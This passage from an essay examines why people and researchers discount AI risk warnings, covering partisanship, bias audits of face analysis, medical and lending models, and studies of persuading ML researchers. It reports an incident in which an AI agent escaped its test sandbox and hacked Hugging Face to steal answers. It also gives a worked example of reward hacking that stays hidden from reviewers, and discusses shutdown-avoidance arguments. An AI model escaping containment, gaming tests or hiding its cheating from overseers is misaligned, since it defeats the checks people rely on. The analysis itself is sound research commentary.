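In two of the polls described earlier, just over half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, both in January and two weeks after Trump's posts calling the fears a hoax. The share of Democrats who thought so was higher in the later poll, but the pollsters and questions differed, so that rise may not be real. If it is, Trump may have kept concern among Republicans from rising too. But since most Republicans were still concerned after his posts, party loyalty doesn't seem to be the main cause of dismissal.

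Politicians are also divided, though not on everything. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), as Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the scores on AI as a whole were largely mixed. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, finds Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side of the backlash.

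Researchers could measure the effect of party directly by showing people the same warning, attributing it at random to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, and comparing how many people in each group ask for the evidence. They would need to test warnings about bias separately from warnings about loss of control, because the polls cover bias poorly and years of argument about DEI may have made bias the more partisan issue.

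Party politics also can't explain the engineer who blames the data or the manager who won't delay a launch, since people of any politics can do both. And a government can set bias aside without a quarrel over "woke AI". In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. This looks more like ranking a concern lower than dismissing it, although people turned down by a biased system may not notice the difference.

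Warnings about catastrophe have found support in the British Parliament. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign. Some advisers had told the group to play down extinction and talk about current issues instead. Its success suggests that it didn't need to, at least with this audience, though lawmakers who accept such a briefing are probably more open to the subject than the rest.

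## Do audits and incidents change minds and products?

People who distrust a messenger may still believe a measurement, especially one they could repeat. Some researchers have therefore published audits instead of arguing that AI systems can be unfair. An audit is a structured test, often by outsiders, that measures a system's errors or harms. Incidents such as security breaches also make harm visible. Both audits and incidents have led companies to change their products. Their effect on people's opinions is harder to see, because companies announce new versions but rarely publish what their engineers believe.

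### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face female or male. They first checked the photographs that researchers already used for such tests. In one set, from the US government, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

So they built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and most had populations near the lightest or darkest end of the range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Combining skin type with gender gave four groups, ranging from 21% of the set (darker-skinned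 women) to 30% (lighter-skinned men).

They ran the programs in April and May 2017. These are the shares of faces that each one mislabelled:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

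Most of the problem doesn't show in the overall error rates in the last column, and even less would have shown with a less balanced set. If the set had had the same mix of people as the government set, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%, with the same error rate for each group.

The European photographs tended to be sharper, which could have affected the results, so *Gender Shades* also looks at South Africa alone, where the photographs were of comparable quality and the members' skin colour varied most. There Microsoft's program got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes. The audit could not establish why. Darker skin may not be the whole cause, because the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

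The companies received the paper in December 2017, with their names removed. *The New York Times* named them the following February.

### The companies that were not named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three companies from the first audit had released new versions, IBM after about two months and the others after about six.

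| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

In 2018, the programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed much like the named companies' programs had before the audit, which suggests that publicity mattered. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Naming several rivals together may have helped, because each risked losing customers to whichever fixed its program first.

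This was not a controlled experiment, because the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, and did not test all five both times. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos had therefore been exposed to some of the publicity itself. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so both might have been improving anyway.

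The missing test matters less for Amazon than for Kairos. If Amazon had improved by 19 percentage points, as Microsoft did, it would have mislabeled about 51% of darker-skinned women in 2017. That is worse than tossing a coin, which is possible but unlikely for a product on sale. Kairos would have started with an error rate of 42%, which is easier to believe. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain the result. For example, Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* describes Gebru as a Microsoft researcher, so the company that ended with the lowest error rate had one of the auditors on its staff.

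The same article is relevant to the argument about whether bias is "in the data". Microsoft expanded its training data, but it also revised its test data and improved the classifier.

Companies can also make a problem look smaller by changing how they measure it. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%.

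### The hospital algorithm

Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the programs' outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's records of the algorithm's inputs, what it was designed to predict and what later happened to the patients, so they could find the cause of the disparity as well as its size.

The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how sick they were, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients.

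Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, but one misses half her appointments because she can't get time off work. Her care will cost less, and the algorithm will correctly predict this and rank her lower for extra help. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but it could still disadvantage Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients could all reduce spending on people who are just as ill.

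They tested this explanation by training three new algorithms that differed only in their targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up.

Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors could consider other information before enrolling patients, but 19.2% of those they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

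The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In an experiment on existing records, the two teams then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were still working towards a version for hospitals.

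In public, the company sounded less impressed. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth Group, Optum's owner, welcoming the "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost." The model did predict cost well, but the hospital needed to know who was ill. A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database also includes the company's defence that the algorithm was "just one of many data elements".

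In a letter quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, New York's regulators told the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company's technical staff were helping to repair the algorithm while its press statement played down the fault. Advocates who judge only by press statements may therefore underestimate how far an audit has persuaded the people who build the product.

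### Audits of language models

Both audits are old and tested much simpler systems than today's language models. More recent audits mostly compare cases that differ in only one respect, a method borrowed from labour economics.

In hiring, the results for race have changed direction, like the gender results described earlier. Gao and colleagues found that a 2023 OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names. That gap is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's models favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026.

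The study doesn't show whether audits caused the shift, because it included only one model from 2023 and did not cover developers' reasons for any changes. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training could explain the pattern, and developers who had read about bias might well have made such changes. If public criticism did cause the shift, it also caused some overcorrection, since an advantage for Black names is unfair too.

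Other hiring tests still show the older pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, using differently worded job advertisements. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at who was unwelcome lowered non-White candidates' scores. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who signalled race and gender through names, whereas the gap here came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. A developer could have trained a model to ignore names without changing how it responds to labels.

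The clearest warning against relying on one test comes from a study of mortgage lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small, freely available models 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They then gave each model the same applications again, but replaced the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

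Three of the four models rejected the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The same model favoured Black names most strongly in the hiring audit, so an employer and a lender could each test it and reach opposite conclusions about whom it disadvantages.

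A fourth model, from Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it rejected both, it usually gave more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood. Lenders in the United States must report their reasons from a standard list, and applicants use them to decide what to fix before reapplying, so more reasons can discourage someone even if the decision is the same. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) looks for another kind of bias that may not show up in decisions, by measuring the margin by which a model prefers approval to denial. If that margin falls from 4 to 1 for a Black applicant, the answer is still "approve", but further bad news is more likely to change it.

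Agarwal and colleagues also told the models to be fair or to ignore the neighbourhood, but this did not reliably shrink the gaps and sometimes widened them. Deleting the neighbourhood's minority percentage from the application would be more sensible, since a lender has no good reason to give it to the model. The audit can't show which decisions were right, because real lenders had rejected all the applications.

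In medicine, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The researchers kept the clinical facts the same and varied the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular Chinese models and found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

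As far as is publicly known, no developer has tied a change in a model to any of these audits, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison like the one for face analysis. The mortgage audit is only weeks old, so developers have had little time to respond. There are also reasons to expect weaker effects than in face analysis. When Microsoft updated its face program, every customer who used the service got the new version, but a lender that has downloaded a free model can keep the old one for years. Many of the audits also test general-purpose models in invented roles, so a developer can reply that nobody should use the model that way.

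Rules may influence mortgage lenders more than embarrassment does. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders, began requiring lenders to document and oversee their AI systems in December 2025 and April 2026, respectively. These requirements predate the mortgage audit, but they give lenders a reason to read it.

### One incident, several readings

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the agent was supposed to solve hacking exercises and tried to steal the answers instead. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible, and five days later OpenAI admitted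 that the model was its own.

People who agree on these facts interpret them differently. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, writes that the agent "ran amok". The same day, in the same magazine, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who thought the agent had cheated rather than rebelled: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Stokel-Walker's article still treats the incident as evidence that powerful AI systems are hard to contain.

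The disagreement is partly about what would make an agent dangerous. Woodward's description can reassure someone who fears that AI will turn against people, but not someone who fears systems that pursue a goal by any available means. An agent can attack another company for a better test score without any malice, and the hospital algorithm also did what its developers asked.

Worried and unworried readers can both find support in OpenAI's technical report. It calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and notes that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It also says the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. But agents had already misused an internal system in May and caused an outage in early July. A worried reader sees these incidents as warnings that OpenAI failed to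 act on, while an unworried reader may see flaws in one test set-up that engineers can repair. Independent testers could settle part of this disagreement by running similar exercises with the safeguards on.

Willison, a software developer, instead thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to the best models makes it harder for people to secure their software. People can easily use an incident to illustrate what they already believed, since it comes without a comparison group. A single break-in cannot show how often break-ins happen, while an audit can find that a program mislabelled 35% of one group and less than 1% of another.

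OpenAI responded with a plan for stronger isolation during tests, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. The effect on opinion is less certain. Several heads of AI companies called for slower development that September, but some of them had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The year's incidents may have made them more willing to act on a worry they had held for years.

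### What a better score leaves out

Companies tend to fix the error that an audit measures without questioning whether the system should be used. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's program became much better at guessing whether a darker-skinned person was a woman or a man. That left open whether software should guess people's gender from their faces at all, and what it should do with people who fit neither label. Better accuracy can also make a harmful use more attractive, since police have more reason to buy a face-recognition system that works.

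The companies did restrict that use in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. New error rates had little to do with these decisions. Campaigners had cited the audit in letters to companies and officials, so it probably helped their case, but it took a political crisis to make the companies act.

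A fix for the problem in *Gender Shades* may not carry over to a related task either, such as checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, including many that do this check. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones.

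Fixes can also cause new harms. IBM responded to the audit's findings by building Diversity in Faces, the dataset it later withdrew because of the privacy lawsuit.

Auditors also need access, which often depends on luck or goodwill. Buolamwini and Gebru could test programs that any developer could use, though researchers who do this may break a company's terms of service. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital willing to share its records. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the photographs Buolamwini and Gebru used, because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Researchers can still study the original results, but they can't easily run the same test on a new program.

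Language models may also change before an audit of them is published. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, published in late August 2026, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked an OpenAI model to choose between patients 30,618 times on a single day in October 2025. They requested the model by a name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time, so a hospital using that name may no longer get the model they tested.

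Finally, it is plausible that repeated alarms make people pay less attention, but the evidence is thin. In the Pew polling described earlier, concern about AI was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, despite three years of audits and incidents. That doesn't look like fatigue, but it doesn't suggest that the audits persuaded many people either. Engineers may have a better reason to lose interest. If one audit finds that models favour Black applicants and the next finds the opposite, a busy reader may conclude that researchers can prove anything, even though the two teams tested different models in different ways.

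## What persuades machine-learning researchers?

Auditors can show a sceptical engineer how many errors a system makes, but people who worry about AI systems more capable than today's have less to count, so they have mostly relied on essays, talks and conversations. A few have measured how machine-learning researchers respond. Nearly all of this evidence concerns scalable safety and existential risk, so it may not apply to warnings about bias.

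### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of how researchers respond to material about AI safety. They picked authors at random from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and gave them eight essays and talks. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it and agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

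Four of the items came from established AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More is different for AI* (2022) and essays by Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Gates contributed a talk about interviews with AI researchers. The others were a talk by Paul Christiano on current alignment research, an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on the danger of AI systems that seek power. They ranked as follows, with "=" marking a tie:

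| Item | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | 6= | not given | 4= |
| Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Researchers found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, though they liked and agreed with it less. People can apparently learn from an argument they don't accept. In their written comments, researchers asked to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

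Readers soon objected that the study measured approval, and that people can approve of an essay without changing their minds. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. They give one essay a 7 for agreement and stay at 1%, then give another a 4 and move to 5%. The first essay would score higher in a study like this one, although only the second changed the researcher's estimate.

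The objection is stronger because the winning item, a set of posts by Steinhardt, contains little about catastrophe. Its main point is that future AI systems will differ in kind from today's. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research exists. Another hoped that Steinhardt's readers would reach the worrying conclusions by themselves some months later. Gates and Burns did not follow up with readers to check whether this happened.

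The researchers' complaint about philosophy is also harder to interpret than it looks, because their favourite, *More is different for AI*, defends the kind of argument they said they disliked. Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach to risk, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. He argues that most machine-learning researchers underrate philosophy, and that engineers who take their own approach seriously should give weight to thought experiments. The researchers may have accepted this because he also thinks philosophers underrate data, or because they saw him as a colleague.

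The study cannot separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who made it. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell had strong reputations in AI, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. Reputation can't explain everything, since Christiano had done influential machine-learning research, yet Christiano's text was among those participants liked least. The text by Gates, whose doctorate was in neuroscience, was the second most liked, but the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. One commenter suggested that giving researchers the same texts under different names would be a better test. Gates thought status probably did matter, but doubted that there would be enough time, money or willing researchers to check.

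### What happens in conversation

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, choosing nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Two of the questions were about arguments for worrying. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

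Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 invalid, so at least 18 did both in a single conversation. Views about the future also changed. Thirty people said at some point that AI would never become as capable as a person in all areas, but nine of them also estimated when it might.

Some researchers who rejected the arguments expected the ordinary course of AI development to solve the problem, or expected testers to catch faults before release. Some thought nobody would give a system such a badly chosen objective, or pointed out that people don't do exactly what others want either. Others trusted people or other AI systems to keep watch. Several of these reasons are predictions that later events can test. For example, the agent that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 counts against the view that developers can safely rely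 on testing to find faults.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. Researchers who had called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect less often than the others, so some of the 42 may simply have found the discussion interesting. But those who had called the argument valid were more likely to report doing something new at work (about 9 of 47, compared with 3 of the other 35).

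Interviewees' stated plans were a poor guide to what they did. Thirteen said they might be interested in working on long-term safety, though almost all of them needed to learn more first or find a specific research question. None of the 13 later reported doing anything new. The 12 interviewees who did report doing something new had either said they weren't interested or given no answer. The numbers are small, and Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, but the results are a reason not to count polite interest as success.

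Another interviewer might also get different results. Gates thinks that being friendly, knowing the arguments well and having status markers such as a Stanford post probably helped.

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes less formal conversations, mostly with doctoral students, at poster sessions, talks and meetings. Hobbhahn found the academics more open than he expected. Many started out thinking of AI as just a tool and were far more worried about people misusing it than about it causing unintended harm. They were less likely to take the subject seriously if he began with extinction, and more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network.

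Professors and postdoctoral researchers dismissed the problem faster than students did, though Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors. Senior people have more to lose if another subject becomes important, but they have also watched earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, which was a reasonable basis for doubt in 2022.

Hobbhahn guessed that even among researchers who agreed that the problem was serious, fewer than one in ten did anything about it. A doctoral student needs publications, and moving into a small field puts those at risk. Such a student accepts the concern but ranks it below finishing a degree, so another essay on the dangers of AI won't help much, but a research question close to their existing work might. Hobbhahn also did better when he explained why some people worry than when he tried to convert anyone. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of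 AI models, gives a reason for this in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. She compares academics' distrust of the AI safety community to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

These are one person's impressions, without a comparison group. Hobbhahn says the conversations became easier over the years, but he can't tell how much of this came from his own practice and seniority and how much from better AI systems, which made the danger easier to imagine.

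The non-profit Arkose offered similar conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 machine-learning professionals and suggested research directions that fitted each person's expertise. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those, or roughly 41% of everyone who had a call, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, so the participants were an unusually willing group. Arkose then closed because it could not find funding.

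### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

Many advocates think researchers dismiss AI safety because they have never learned about it. A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) supports this view. ("P(doom)" is slang for how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

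Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the results:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
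| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher can think advocates exaggerate a risk and still want colleagues to take it seriously, so an advocate who hears "overstated" shouldn't assume the conversation is over.

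Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their main goal is. An agent that has to win customers can't do so after someone switches it off, for example, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it that aim. Only 21% of participants knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

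People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity correlated even less with thinking that researchers should be concerned (0.09). The difference was clearer on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, which 15% of people who knew more about scalable oversight believed, compared with 41% of the rest.

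Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Including safety researchers in the sample could also produce a correlation, even if learning about a safety idea doesn't change anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 ordinary researchers know the idea, and half of them are concerned, as are half of the other 80. If ten safety researchers join the sample, all of whom know the idea and are concerned, then 20 of the 30 people who know it are concerned, or 67%, compared with 50% of those who don't.

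The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from ignorance of how AI works. Neither conclusion follows from the correlations alone.

Researchers can agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence," well or fairly well. Thirty of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment but called the argument for it valid once they heard it.

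Field's survey included a better test of whether teaching works. Participants rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology: one by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute passage is also a weak form of teaching. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. One complained that a passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

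A live event seems to have had more effect, though on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. After the talk, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. The 89 people who completed both surveys were mostly from outside universities. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

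Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experts may have already known the arguments or seen weaknesses in them. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers, which counts against the idea that familiarity reliably creates concern. But newcomers who weren't worried probably didn't attend a talk with a title like that. The study also had no control group, and Soares, who co-wrote it, gave the talk.

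### Turning a worry into a research problem

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and a sceptic who says that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky believes he has described a specific mechanism by which an AI could escape. More such forecasts won't settle the dispute, because the sceptic doesn't accept them as evidence. Both might accept an experiment on an existing system.

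*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, offered researchers experiments of this sort. As Roytburg and Miller recount, it turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a technical agenda with five problems. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
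- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to check every decision about what to throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

These problems suit researchers who want to publish, since each allows experiments and measurable progress. Hobbhahn found such papers useful because academics took them more seriously than blog posts. Later agendas, including *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Schulman and Steinhardt helped write, have followed the same approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research from both sides of the field, including work on testing whether advanced models could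 sabotage their users and the study by Birhane and colleagues of the values expressed in machine-learning papers.

The growth of safety research at major conferences, described earlier, is what one would expect if the strategy worked. But it came after ChatGPT, when AI systems improved quickly and more money became available, so nobody can say how much of it the agendas caused. Few of the new papers address catastrophic risks directly, though their methods may still prove useful against those risks.

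A research problem can also lose its connection to the worry behind it. Roytburg and Miller mention that critics call it "safetywashing" when researchers treat a good benchmark score as proof that a system is safe. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics preferred to describe their existing topic as safety research rather than change it much, and admits he did this himself.

### From a faked test to scalable oversight

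Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write code and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and an engineer can look for it today by running tests the agent has never seen.

Now suppose the company has no extra tests and relies on reviewers to read the code. The agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers catch the 80 obvious tricks but miss the 20 subtle ones. The company penalises the agent for each trick they catch. If training removes exactly those tricks, cheating falls from 100 tasks to 20, which is a real improvement. But the number that reviewers catch falls from 80 to zero, so anyone relying on the company's records could conclude that the agent no longer cheats.

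On harder tasks reviewers understand less of the code, so 20 of the tricks might be obvious and 80 subtle. The same training would then leave 80 cases of cheating, and reviewers would still record none. Researchers can already study how people can correct errors they can't recognise, which is the question for scalable oversight. They can ask novices to supervise an agent on tasks that experts can mark, give some of the novices a second AI that criticises the agent's code, and count how many hidden faults each group finds.

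The example supports less than some advocates would like, because work doesn't always get harder to check as it gets harder to do. A computer can check a difficult mathematical proof written in the right format, even if no person could have found it. The AI critics may also improve as fast as the agents they check, so the number of hidden faults might not grow.

Faking a test also shows only that an agent exploits its reward. The claim that it would resist being switched off needs separate evidence. If Steinhardt is right that future systems will differ in kind from today's, experiments with novices and present-day agents may be a poor guide to them, which would weaken reassuring results as much as alarming ones. An advocate who uses this example should distinguish what was measured from what is extrapolated, especially when the audience has complained about speculation.

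### Choosing arguments for their effect

After reading the pilot study, advocates may be tempted to leave out whatever puts researchers off. In the online discussion of its results, one commenter suggested introducing arguments as uncontroversially as possible, starting from a person's existing views and gradually leading to conclusions they hadn't considered. Another found this frightening because the technique works equally well for false conclusions, and thought advocates should discard any argument that would be just as strong if it were false. The first commenter replied that they had never suggested saying anything untrue, and would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on them.

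Leahy and Gabe, who want progress towards AGI to stop, criticise people who privately agree with them but publicly support only milder measures to seem reasonable. They consider hiding a belief to be lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, even if every sentence is true.

By this standard, an advocate may start with the technical problem and discuss catastrophe later, since the listener ends up knowing what the advocate thinks. But it is deceptive to let a researcher join a project believing it is only about reliable software if the advocate thinks its main purpose is to prevent extinction. Hobbhahn's habit of not mentioning existential risk unless someone asked falls between these cases. It is easier to defend in a five-minute chat at a poster than in a conversation with someone about to change careers.

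Honesty may also be more persuasive. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. A critic answered that confidence is fine but that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to their audience. Hobbhahn's conversations with academics suggest starting gently, but that evidence, like MIRI's, is only personal experience. To compare the two approaches fairly, the same speaker could open with extinction for one randomly chosen group of researchers and with a technical problem for another, and tell both groups everything by the end. The researchers could then estimate the risk and say whether they felt misled.

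Another critic of the pilot study thought that advocates who only ask which wording works take for granted that their arguments are correct and that researchers who disagree have nothing to teach them. Hobbhahn's conversations suggest that advocates can learn from these researchers. Academics pointed out steps missing from his reasoning and told him about research on interpretability and robustness that he hadn't known existed.

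## Do ethics courses, codes and review requirements work?

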